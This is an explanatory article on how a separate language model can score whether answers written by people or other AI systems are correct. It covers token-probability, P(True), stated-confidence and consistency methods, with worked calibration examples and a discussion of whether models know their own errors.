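# Scoring answers from people and other AI systems with a separate model

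## What does it mean to score an answer someone else wrote?

A large language model produces text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. People mostly use these models to write answers, but the same model can also read an existing answer and return a number for how likely it is to be right. The answer may come from a person, a supplier's chatbot or another model. The person or system that wrote the answer is the author, and the model that scores it is the verifier. Research papers also call the author a generator and the verifier a judge or grader. Developers use the scores to decide which answers a person should check and to audit systems they did not build.

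A customer writes to a shop's help desk that she has opened the headphones she bought on 3 March, and asks whether she can still return them. A support agent replies that she can return them within 30 days of delivery, even with the box opened, as long as all the parts are in it. Her message and the reply form a prompt-response pair. What can a model that wrote neither text determine about the reply?

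A scoring model can conclude a good deal about manner, and companies already use models for this. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) ran 18 models on 3,000 real contact-center transcripts. Human reviewers at contact centers typically audit under 5% of calls, while a model can read them all and answer questions such as whether the agent greeted the customer. The transcript shows whether there was a greeting, but not whether 30 days is the shop's rule.

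The number at issue here concerns the rule. Write x for the prompt and y for the answer. The confidence score c(x, y) is an estimate of

P(y is correct | x, y),

the probability that this answer to this question is correct, given both texts. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, define their target this way. Any single reply is simply right or wrong, so the probability has to describe how far the evidence in the pair goes: of all the replies that look this good on this evidence, what share are right?

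The formula doesn't depend on who wrote y. *MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test scoring methods on ready-made multiple-choice options, treating them as if the model had written them. Cleanlab's commercial *Trustworthy Language Model (TLM)* gives any response to a prompt, including one written by a person, a score between 0 and 1. For a question about the first month of the year, it scores "January" 0.9998 and "February" 0.047.

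Calling an answer "correct" requires a standard. In the headphones example, the standard is the shop's policy on the day of the reply. Researchers often count an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer passes a cut-off. In one case that Liu and colleagues re-examined, the same scoring method could rank at the top or the bottom depending on where they set that cut-off.

### What the score is not

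An author's confidence in an answer doesn't establish that the answer is correct. The support agent may have felt sure when typing "30 days" and still been wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model rate how sure a sentence sounds, from 0 to 100, while ignoring what it knows about the subject. A short, decisive falsehood scores near 100 under this prompt. When the author is a model, it can also attach a confidence number to its answer as it writes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares that number with the result of a second call, in which the answer is already fixed and the model gives the probability that the answer is true.

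When an author is certain of a wrong answer, a second model's confidence in that answer can differ greatly from the author's own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give the example of a model that confidently dated America's entry into the Second World War to 1942 instead of 1941. The model's own certainty gave no sign of the error, but a second model reading the same answer assigned the token "1942" a low probability.

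That kind of probability is useful evidence, but it is not the target either. A model gets the likelihood of a whole answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Longer answers therefore tend to have lower likelihoods. Twenty tokens at 0.9 each give about 0.12. Wording also affects the likelihood. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) point out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" compete for the same probability even where they mean the same thing. If a model puts 0.9 on an idea that has ten equally common phrasings, each phrasing gets 0.09, even though the idea is no less likely to be right. Likelihood can also be misleadingly high. Ma and colleagues note that a final answer can be highly likely given the faulty reasoning that leads up to it, as when a mistake in a worked sum makes the wrong total the natural next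 thing to write.

Uncertainty can also apply to the question as a whole. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, write this uncertainty as U(x), because it depends only on the prompt and measures how widely the possible answers vary. They write confidence as C(x, y), because it belongs to one particular answer, and they found it the more reliable guide to whether that answer was correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a model to estimate a question-level quantity called P(IK), short for "I know", which is the probability that the model itself would answer a given question correctly. P(IK) was 18% for an obscure question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It would be 18% whether an author had written "Idaho", the right answer, or "Texas", a wrong one.

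### What the verifier can and cannot see

When an answer comes from an outside author, the verifier has only the prompt and the text. A developer who runs the model that wrote the answer can also get the probability the model gave each token as it wrote, and its internal states, which are the numbers inside the network as it finishes the answer. The developer can also sample the model several times, say, ten times, to see whether it keeps giving the same answer.

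Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how much some of this access helps. They had a small model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all of them about a supplied passage. They scored the same answers in several ways and measured how often each method ranked a random correct answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier on the model's internal states reached 0.88, and the average token probability reached 0.80. Asking the same model to judge its answer as text reached 0.72. A classifier that read only text but had trained on graded answers also reached 0.80, so an auditor can still score answers usefully without access to the model's internals. These results come from one small model, and a stronger judge might do better than 0.72.

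If the author is a person, most of that evidence never existed. The support agent has no token probabilities, and nobody kept her discarded drafts. A verifier can still produce its own alternative replies, but the differences among them show where the verifier is unsure, and the agent may have been unsure about other parts.

The remaining loss, which is more ordinary and probably does more damage, is that the verifier may not have all the information the author had. Suppose the shop gives loyalty members 60 days, and the agent can see on her screen that this customer is a member. She replies "60 days". If the verifier has only the customer's message, it has no support for a figure twice the usual one. A low score is then a fair estimate of the chance that the reply is right given part of x, but that is the wrong quantity because the agent was answering all of x.

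Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured the effect by changing only what the judging model saw. The judge flagged 80% of the correct sentences in a set of news summaries as errors when it couldn't see the source article, and 31% when it could. On 1,100 claims from a fact-checking collection, the false alarm rate for well-supported claims fell from 43% to 15% once the judge had the document. They also observe that standard judging templates have no slot for the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model) or for the policy the answer's author had to follow. An auditor who uses such a template on a supplier's chatbot will tend to mark down the answers that depended most on the supplier's instructions.

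A judge that lacks the source material can also score a bad answer too highly. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an assistant was given three passages and said they did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this careful reply passed it all three times. When it was also shown the passages, it found a price range in the first one.

Adding incomplete context can make a judge less accurate. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked which internet standard was in force on a given date. The same answer was right for an early date and wrong for a later one. They gave four judges the texts of the old and new standards, and in some runs added a record of which standards had replaced which, with half its entries missing. Of 24 outdated citations whose entries were missing from the record, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 with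 the texts alone and 1 when it also had the record. The other three judges also caught fewer with the record.

Cleanlab accordingly tells its users to supply the same prompt the author had, including instructions, context and message history. That is good advice when the auditor can get them. If the author never had the relevant fact, the auditor has to choose between judging how well the author used the information available and judging whether the answer is true. The judging prompt in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) takes the first approach, instructing the model to assess a support agent only on information the agent could see. That is a fair way to grade an agent's conduct, but the customer with the headphones needs to know whether the reply is true, and it can be false even if the agent did nothing wrong.

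Sometimes nobody has the missing context, because the person asking never gave it. For example, a good answer to "Is coffee good for you?" depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) added such details to vague questions and found that agreement between evaluators rose by 3 to 10 percentage points. In some cases, the ranking of two competing models flipped. An answer to such a question has no definite probability of being correct until someone supplies the missing context.

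### Two origins

Scoring finished answers with a separate model took its current form in work on school mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained one model to write solutions, drew 100 solutions from it for each training problem, and marked each as right or wrong by its final answer. They used those marks to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution to a given problem was correct. At test time, the first model produced 100 attempts and the verifier picked the best. This improved results about as much as making the first model 30 times bigger. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that their marking counted a solution as correct even if it reached the right final answer through bad reasoning, which meant the verifier was trained to score such solutions highly.

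Kadavath and colleagues dropped the special training a year later. They showed a model a question and a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability the model gave to "(A)", which they called P(True). They wanted models to evaluate their own answers, but they first tried the format on options from existing multiple-choice tests, which the model had not written. Their largest model was well calibrated on these, apart from some overconfidence at the extremes. They also noted that a model has no explicit way to tell its own tokens from tokens a third party supplied, so the procedure is the same for both kinds of answer, though it may not work equally well for both.

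### Measuring a verifier on 100 answers

Suppose the shop's manager checks 100 replies against the policy and finds 60 correct and 40 wrong. A verifier has given each reply one of three scores.

| Score | Replies | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 30 | 4 | 26 | 13% |

To act on the scores, the manager needs a threshold. If she accepts every reply that scores 0.8 or above, she accepts 56 of the 60 correct replies, a true acceptance rate of 93%. She also accepts 14 of the 40 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 35%. Precision, the share of accepted replies that are correct, is 56 out of 70, or 80%. A threshold of 0.9 raises precision to 95% and cuts the false acceptance rate to 5%, but the true acceptance rate drops to 63%, and 22 correct replies go back for checking.

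AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold. Pairing every correct reply with every wrong one gives 2,400 pairs. The correct reply has the higher score in 1,912 of them, and the two tie in 396. Counting each tie as half gives 2,110 out of 2,400, or 0.88.

This verifier ranks replies well, but its scores are poorly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the replies are correct. For example, only 13% of the replies scored 0.7 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between score and frequency over all the replies, is 0.25. Once the manager has her 100 checked replies, she can easily correct the scores by relabeling 0.9 as 0.95, 0.8 as 0.60 and 0.7 as 0.13. This nearly eliminates the gap on these replies, and the AUROC stays at 0.88 because the ranking doesn't change.

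Alves and Vermeersch report a similar real case. Their classifier on internal states had an AUROC of 0.88 but an ECE of 0.22, because its scores were too low. Platt scaling, which fits a smooth rising curve from scores to frequencies, reduced the ECE to 0.006 without changing the ranking.

A verifier with the opposite fault can't be repaired this way. If it gave every reply 0.60, it would be perfectly calibrated on the manager's sample but useless for choosing between replies, with an AUROC of 0.5. The confidence Gemma stated with its own answers came close to this, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.57. When Alves and Vermeersch required 95% accuracy among accepted answers, they could still accept 62% of answers using the badly calibrated classifier, but none using Gemma's stated confidence.

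Precision and calibration also depend on how often the author is right, so both can change a lot when the author does. If the verifier, the 0.8 threshold and both acceptance rates stay the same, but a new supplier's replies are correct only 30% of the time, precision falls from 80% to 53%. Replies with a relabelled score of 0.95 are then correct about 84% of the time. In practice, the acceptance rates may change too. Alves and Vermeersch tested their classifier on six new sets of questions, on which Gemma was right 65% of the time instead of 81%. At the same threshold, precision fell from 0.95 to 0.88 and the true acceptance rate from 0.76 to 0.63.

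## How can an off-the-shelf model put a number on someone else's answer?

A developer can produce the scores in the manager's table using an ordinary language model with no extra training. The developer can measure the probability the model assigns to the answer's text, ask the model whether the answer is true, ask it for a percentage, or have it answer the question itself and compare the two answers. The method that takes the least computation requires the model to read the answer once. Of the methods described below, the one that takes the most has the model write eight answers of its own and then assess the given one.

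### Measuring surprise

To measure surprise, a developer gives the verifier the question followed by the author's answer and, at each position, reads off the probability of the token the author used. A single pass through the network yields all of these probabilities, and the verifier writes nothing. Gorbett and Jana combine them into cross-model perplexity (CMP):

CMP(x, y) = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

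T is the number of tokens in the answer, yₜ is the token at position t, p is the verifier's probability, and the sum runs over all positions. Dividing by T keeps a long answer from scoring badly just for being long, as it would on raw likelihood.

Suppose the verifier gives the four tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5. The perplexity is 1.3. If the last token is instead a date with a probability of 0.005, the perplexity rises to 4.2. A developer who wants a score that rises with confidence can use 1/perplexity, which is 0.75 for the first answer and 0.24 for the second. These scores lie between 0 and 1, but they are geometric means of the token probabilities, not calibrated confidence scores.

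The same pass gives a second measure, cross-model entropy (CME):

CME(x, y) = −(1/T) Σₜ Σ_w p(w | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) log p(w | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here w runs over every token in the verifier's vocabulary. Perplexity measures how unlikely the author's tokens were under the verifier, while entropy measures how uncertain the verifier was at each position. If the verifier assigns a probability of 0.97 to "1941" and 0.01 to "1942", the answer "1942" has high perplexity and low entropy. If it spreads its probability evenly over 20 different years, the entropy is high whichever year the author picks. For a one-token answer, the verifier's distribution depends only on the question, so the entropy measures how hard the question is for the verifier and is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

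Gorbett and Jana tested both measures with seven open models of 270 million to 8 billion parameters. They paired the models as author and verifier and used up to 2,000 questions from each of several standard tests. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, CMP had a mean AUROC of 0.73 over 15 pairs, compared with 0.59 for the author's own entropy, which measures how unsure the author was as it wrote. CMP did better in 12 of the 15 pairs. In the best case, CMP reached 0.90 on OLMo-7B's answers with Qwen-7B as the verifier, while OLMo-7B's own entropy was no better than guessing, at 0.50.

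The gain comes from confident errors that the two models don't share. For one pair of models on MMLU, Gorbett and Jana sorted the questions into four groups by which models answered correctly. When only the answering model was wrong, CMP was about nine times its average over the other three groups. The answering model's entropy was about the same in all four.

MMLU is also about the easiest setting for this method. The author's answer is a letter, so there is only one way to write it, and the perplexity depends on the probability the verifier gives that letter. This is close to checking whether the verifier would have picked the same option.

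On the other tests, the advantage shrinks or reverses. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written-out solutions, CMP averaged 0.62 against 0.58 for the author's entropy. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short free-text answers, the author's entropy did better than CMP, scoring 0.78 against 0.75 when the models had only the question and 0.73 against 0.66 when they also had a supporting passage. With the passage, CME scored 0.74, slightly above the author's entropy.

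CMP did worst on TriviaQA with Mistral-7B as author and Qwen-7B as verifier. It scored 0.42, meaning the verifier tended to assign lower probability to right answers than to wrong ones. Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85 on the same answers. The two models' accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, and Gorbett and Jana conclude that disagreement stops being useful when the verifier has the same gaps as the author. Across all the TriviaQA pairs with a passage, CMP worked better the more the verifier's accuracy exceeded the author's (correlation 0.63), but there was no such relationship on MMLU.

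Averaging over tokens can't be the main reason for the weak result on GSM8K. It does dilute the effect of a single unlikely token. If every token in a 200-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11, and lowering one token to 0.005 raises it only to 1.14. But Gorbett and Jana also tried scoring just the final number, and this was slightly worse than scoring the full solution at picking out the questions to pass to the stronger model (0.665 against 0.682). A more likely reason is the effect that Ma and colleagues described, where a wrong total looks natural after the faulty working that led to it.

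Three limits matter for auditing. First, in every pair the verifier was at least as accurate as the author, so the results don't cover a small model checking a human expert or a stronger commercial system. Second, CMP can penalise a correct answer for its phrasing, a particular worry with human authors. Third, the developer needs the verifier's probabilities for text the verifier didn't write. *PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the interfaces to GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini don't provide token probabilities, so a developer will usually have to measure surprise with an open model.

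### Asking whether the answer is true

With P(True), we ask the verifier whether the answer is true and use the probability it gives to "True" as the score, instead of the probabilities it gives to each word of the answer. This also takes one reading. In principle, it avoids the phrasing problem because the verifier is predicting a verdict rather than the author's words.

A model may split its probability between several spellings of the same verdict. The implementation in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore adds up the probabilities of the common forms of "True" and of "False", including those in uppercase or with a leading space. If the forms of "True" total 0.54 and those of "False" total 0.06, a developer can divide 0.54 by the combined total of 0.60 to get a score of 0.9.

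Gorbett and Jana asked the same small verifiers this question and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. They also had the verifier answer the original question and checked whether its answer matched the one being scored. The table gives the mean AUROC of each method. It leaves out pairs of models whose accuracies are within about five percentage points of each other, so some of the figures differ slightly from those above.

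| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K | Verifier's work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 | One reading |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 | One reading |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 | One reading |
| Match with verifier's own answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 | Writing one answer |

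P(True) was barely better than guessing on three of the four tests. The bottom row shows that the verifiers often had the information to do better, but asking for a verdict didn't elicit it. For example, Qwen-7B solved 90% of the GSM8K problems. When it checked the answers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, comparing them with its own answers gave an AUROC of 0.99, while asking it for a verdict gave 0.64.

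Gorbett and Jana say only that this fits the known weaknesses of such prompts in models without special training. A plausible explanation is that these models spend most of their training predicting the next word, and judging a finished answer is a different skill. With P(True), the verifier also has to judge in a single step, without working through the problem. Even so, P(True) beat perplexity for 6 of the 15 GSM8K pairs, including all four in which the answers came from the 270-million-parameter Gemma model, which got only 5% of the problems right.

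Larger models may give better-calibrated scores. Kadavath and colleagues got well-calibrated values of P(True) from their largest model, as described earlier. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They showed each model the four options of each MMLU question one at a time and asked whether each option was correct. The expected calibration error of P(True) was about half as large for the larger chat model as for the smaller one in the Llama (0.11 versus 0.23) and Gemma (0.32 versus 0.65) families, but only slightly lower in the Qwen family (0.19 versus 0.21).

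Their results also show that the chat versions of the models, which are the kind most developers have, were less well calibrated. The six models had an average calibration error on P(True) of about 0.10 before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and about 0.29 afterwards in the normal chat format. The small verifiers in Gorbett and Jana's experiment had all been through this kind of training too.

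Using a larger model isn't enough to fix this, though. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) with three models answering questions about tables. One of them, Google's Gemini, scored 0.51 on P(True) but 0.81 when it stated its confidence.

A developer can also train the verifier for the job. Cobbe and colleagues did this for mathematics, and *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) did it with models of 3 to 72 billion parameters that learned from graded answers. Neither result is strong evidence about how an off-the-shelf model would perform. Gorbett and Jana's table shows that a developer shouldn't assume a small chat model can judge answers just because it can answer the questions.

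### Asking for a percentage

The verifier can also write its confidence as a number when asked, "How likely is it that this answer is correct, from 0 to 100?" This takes one short call and needs no token probabilities, so it works with any chat system.

Models tend to give high scores. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from Any Language Model and Enhancing Their Trustworthiness* (Chen and Mueller, 2023) found that ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 tended to be above 90 whatever the answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small chat models, with three to nine billion parameters, still give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

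Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked models to state, as a percentage, how likely each of their MMLU options was to be correct. The average calibration error for the six chat models was about 0.61, twice the error for P(True). Only one option in four is correct, so a model that gave 86% to every option would have the same error. With a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high", the average error was about 0.50.

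Larger commercial models can do far better. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* used a second call to get a score it labels P(True), which the models wrote out as a number because the experiment had no access to token probabilities. On 99 trivia questions, these scores had an AUROC of 0.92 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.96 for Claude Sonnet 5. The models were scoring their own answers. The figures are also imprecise because the models got only nine and eight questions wrong, respectively, but they do show that the method isn't hopeless.

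The score depends on how the developer words the question. In the same experiment, two rewordings changed the scores of identical answers by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

The answer's position in the conversation also affects its score. Chat models receive text in turns labelled as coming from the user or the assistant, which is the model itself. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either a user turn or an assistant turn. When it appeared in the assistant's turn, stated percentages were 18 points higher on average, P(True) was 16 points higher, and the models were worse calibrated. A developer scoring an outside answer should therefore put it in the user's turn.

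Question difficulty also distorts a model's stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) tested commercial models on a range of tasks and found them most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. If the same holds when a model scores outside answers, a stated 85% will be too low for easy questions and too high for hard ones. The manager's relabelling trick would then work only while the mix of easy and hard questions stayed the same.

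### Comparing the answer with the verifier's own

The best method in Gorbett and Jana's table was to have the verifier write one answer of its own and check whether it matched the answer being scored. This worked especially well for mathematics, perhaps because two models that make mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number. But a single attempt gives only a yes or a no, and free-text answers seldom match word for word. Chen and Mueller's BSDetector deals with both problems by taking several samples and comparing their meanings. They designed it for a model checking its own answers, but its prompts have a slot for a proposed answer, where a user can insert someone else's.

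This example of the calculation uses a short version of the headphones question: "How many days does a customer have to return opened headphones to this shop?" The agent has answered "30 days", and the verifier doesn't have the shop's policy.

The verifier first answers the question five times, reasoning step by step, at a setting that makes its answers vary. A small classifier then compares each sample with the agent's answer and estimates the probability that the two contradict each other. It does this in both orders and averages the results. Subtracting the average from 1 gives a non-contradiction score s. A second score, r, is 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 if they aren't. Chen and Mueller combine them with a weight of 0.8:

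o = 0.8s + 0.2r

The average of o over the five samples is the observed consistency, O.

Suppose the verifier answers "30 days" once and "14 days" four times, and the non-contradiction scores are 0.95 for the match and 0.05 for each of the others. The match contributes 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96. The others contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 each. The consistency is therefore

O = (0.96 + 4 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.224.

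Next comes what Chen and Mueller call self-reflection. The verifier sees the question with the proposed answer and chooses between "correct" (worth 1), "incorrect" (0) and "I am not sure" (0.5). A second prompt asks whether it is really sure and has it choose again. They use these options because the percentages were always so high. If the verifier says "incorrect" and then "I am not sure", the self-reflection score S is 0.25. The final score gives consistency a weight of 0.7:

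C = 0.7O + 0.3S = 0.7 × 0.224 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.23.

This calculation doesn't use the shop's actual policy. A score of 0.23 is sensible if the policy is 14 days, because the agent's answer is wrong, but she would get the same score if the policy were 30 days and her answer were right. In that case, if she had wrongly written "14 days", four of the five samples would have matched, and the consistency would have been 0.776. With two verdicts of "correct", her answer would have scored 0.84. When the verifier is consistently wrong, the method ranks the false answer above the true one.

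Consistency reflects a model's own uncertainty when it checks an answer it wrote, but with an outside answer it reflects only whether the verifier agrees, and the verifier can disagree every time.

More samples won't fix this, because models repeat their mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, all three additional samples agreed with the wrong answer on four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. In a medical example from Zhou and colleagues, three of four leading models, asked which side of a brain scan was abnormal, answered "right" when the lesion was on the patient's left. Radiologists view scans as if facing the patient, so the patient's left appears on the right of the image. Sampling those models again produced the same mistake, so a consistency check did not flag it. Used as a verifier, any of the three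 would mark down a radiologist who correctly wrote "left".

BSDetector did well in Chen and Mueller's own tests, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and an older OpenAI model each scored their own answers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the AUROC was 0.95 on GSM8K, 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on commonsense questions, compared with 0.83, 0.66 and 0.51 for self-reflection alone. We can't assume these figures hold for answers from elsewhere, because consistency then measures how well an answer agrees with the scoring model's own answers.

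Chen and Mueller also ran one test in which one model verified another's answers. GPT-4 marked an older model's TriviaQA answers as correct or incorrect, and it was right 84% of the time. They then applied BSDetector to GPT-4's verdicts to find the least certain ones. Having people recheck those gave more reliable results than having them recheck a random selection. This is a somewhat different use of the method, because the score describes how far to trust the verifier on a given answer. An auditor can use it to decide which verdicts are worth having a person recheck.

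BSDetector needs seven calls per answer, five for the samples and two for self-reflection, and the classifier adds negligible compute by comparison. Doubling the samples to ten raised the AUROC on GSM8K only from 0.95 to 0.96. Removing the step-by-step reasoning had a larger effect, lowering the AUROC to 0.84. An auditor comparing several suppliers on the same question can reuse the five samples, because they don't depend on the answer under review. Scoring four suppliers' answers would then take 13 calls instead of 28.

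### A commercial version

Chen and Mueller did this work at Cleanlab, whose Trustworthy Language Model (TLM) has the same two components. Cleanlab says that by default TLM samples eight answers from an underlying model, measures how far they contradict one another, and then has the model reflect on the given response. A setting that uses less compute takes four samples, and the one that uses the least takes none and relies on a brief reflection.

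Cleanlab's *Cheat sheet / FAQ for TLM* tells users to pass in the original prompt without adding instructions such as "evaluate this response". When TLM generates the response itself, its score also uses statistics from generation, such as token probabilities. It doesn't use these to score a response from another source, so that score is based on less evidence.

The same FAQ says a correct response may score low if the underlying model would probably get similar questions wrong, as in the headphones problem. Cleanlab's *Advanced Usage* lists other reasons for a low score, including that the response is unlike the model's training data, which could put some human writing at a disadvantage.

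That guide also contains an unintended example of missing knowledge. TLM gave 0.41 to an answer about the ISBN of *Katabasis* by R.F. Kuang, with the explanation that this did not appear to be a known book by her. It is a real novel, published in 2025. The ISBN may well have been wrong, but the score was also lower because the underlying model didn't recognize the book.

Cleanlab demonstrates how to score outside answers using a small set of human-written space trivia. The table shows some of the lowest and highest scores.

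| Human-written answer | Score |
|---|---|
| The Moon is a planet | 0.053 |
| Jupiter is all gas, with no solid areas | 0.093 |
| Venus is the hottest planet because it is closest to the Sun | 0.478 |
| Mars shows signs of supporting life: large bodies of surface water and an oxygen-rich atmosphere | 0.537 |
| Pluto is a dwarf planet | 0.939 |
| There are eight planets in the solar system | 0.986 |

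The scores correctly place all four answers that Cleanlab's demonstration treats as bad well below the good ones. But the Venus answer is plainly false (Mercury is closest to the Sun), and it scored about five times as high as the Jupiter answer and nine times as high as the Moon answer. The Mars answer scored higher still, enough to pass a cutoff of 0.5, although the question came with a passage describing a thin atmosphere and a cold desert.

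Cleanlab doesn't explain the Venus score. It may be that the sentence is half true, since Venus is the hottest planet and only the reason is wrong. BSDetector's consistency score penalises contradiction, and a sampled answer saying the heat comes from a thick atmosphere doesn't directly contradict a sentence saying it comes from distance. A classifier might label the two as different but not contradictory, which would leave the non-contradiction score high. If TLM compares answers in a similar way, it will be better at catching wrong facts than wrong explanations.

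The demonstration shows what TLM does with human answers, but only on a few examples that Cleanlab chose. Cleanlab also publishes benchmarks in which TLM beats its competitors, but a vendor's account of its own product is weak evidence of how well it works. A developer would learn more by running TLM on a few hundred answers that people have already marked.

In *Letter from the CEO*, Northcutt (2026) announced on 28 January 2026 that Handshake, which runs a career network and supplies AI labs with training data, had acquired Cleanlab, including its technology for evaluating language models. Cleanlab had already created a public repository for an open-source version of TLM on 17 December 2025, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. With this version, developers run the scoring code themselves and pay a model provider directly for the calls.

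Scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable. The hosted tool gave "February" a score of 0.047 in the earlier example. In Cleanlab's *Quickstart* for the open-source version, a sentence with the same wrong answer scored 0.00000003. Both scores are rightly low, but anyone who changes the version, the quality setting or the underlying model will need to choose the threshold again.

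## Does the model that wrote an answer know better whether it is right?

The scores described so far come from a separate model that only reads the answer. If the developer can reach the author, asking how sure the author is seems better, because the author may have evidence that isn't in the answer. A support agent who types "30 days" may remember looking up the policy that morning or may remember guessing, and the reply looks the same either way. Methods that rely on a model's own confidence assume that a language model, too, has private information about whether the answer it has just written is right.

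A model may be able to predict its own mistakes without predicting them better than another model would. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident about its chances on a task, but most predicted their successes better than chance. A model can do that just by recognizing hard questions, which another model can recognize too. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a model has privileged access to its own state only if it does better than a different model with the same external information. For correctness, this means the model that wrote an answer has to predict whether it is right more accurately than another model given the same text.

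### Borrowed confidence

*Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) gave an early sign that confidence from another model might work just as well as confidence from the model that wrote the answer. At the time, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 didn't give developers token probabilities, so developers could only ask them to state their confidence as a number. The researchers instead took the answer from GPT-4 and the confidence from Llama 2, a weaker open model. Llama 2 answered the same multiple-choice question without seeing GPT-4's answer, and the probability it gave its own choice became the score for GPT-4's answer.

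Shrivastava and colleagues ranked GPT-4's answers by confidence and averaged its accuracy over every cut-off, from the few most confident answers to all of them. This measure is different from AUROC. Random scores would give 73.5%, GPT-4's overall accuracy. Its stated confidence gave 80.5% on average across 12 sets of questions. Llama 2's probabilities gave 82.1% and did better on nine of the 12 sets, and a mixture of the two gave 83.4%. Even a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that got only 47% of the questions right was at least about as useful as GPT-4's stated confidence. They suggest that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

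This result shows that GPT-4's stated confidence was poor, but its hidden token probabilities may have been more informative. GPT-4 stated a confidence of exactly 0.9 for half of the questions, which makes it impossible to rank those questions against each other. For Llama 2, where both measures were available, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.74, compared with only 0.55 for stated confidence. GPT-4's token probabilities might have performed better than Llama 2's.

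A year later, *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2024) found that signs of error also carry over between models. The researchers reworded, reordered and trimmed prompts, recorded how much a model's answers changed, and fitted a simple classifier to predict from those changes whether the model's answer was right. A classifier fitted to one model worked on other models' answers to the same set of questions.

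### Llama and Qwen predict each other

*Generalized Correctness Models* tests the assumption with two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Both models wrote full answers to MMLU questions, and a judge model marked them against the correct answers. The researchers then trained each model to predict the marks, once on its own answers and once on the other model's. Each training run used about 10,000 marked answers, and the test used about 3,500 more. The prompt named the model that wrote the answer and asked for "yes" or "no", and the score was the probability of "yes". They ran everything both with the answer shown and with it hidden.

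| Predictor | Author | Accuracy, answer shown | AUROC, answer shown | Accuracy, answer hidden | AUROC, answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 80.7% | 0.788 | 77.6% | 0.747 |
| Qwen | Llama | 84.4% | 0.875 | 78.2% | 0.753 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 84.6% | 0.838 | 83.1% | 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 84.4% | 0.784 | 82.8% | 0.732 |

With the answer in view, Qwen was clearly better than Llama at judging Llama's answers. But Qwen also gets more MMLU questions right (83.5%, against Llama's 78.3%). Llama could have had some private information about its answers and still judged them less accurately because it has less general knowledge.

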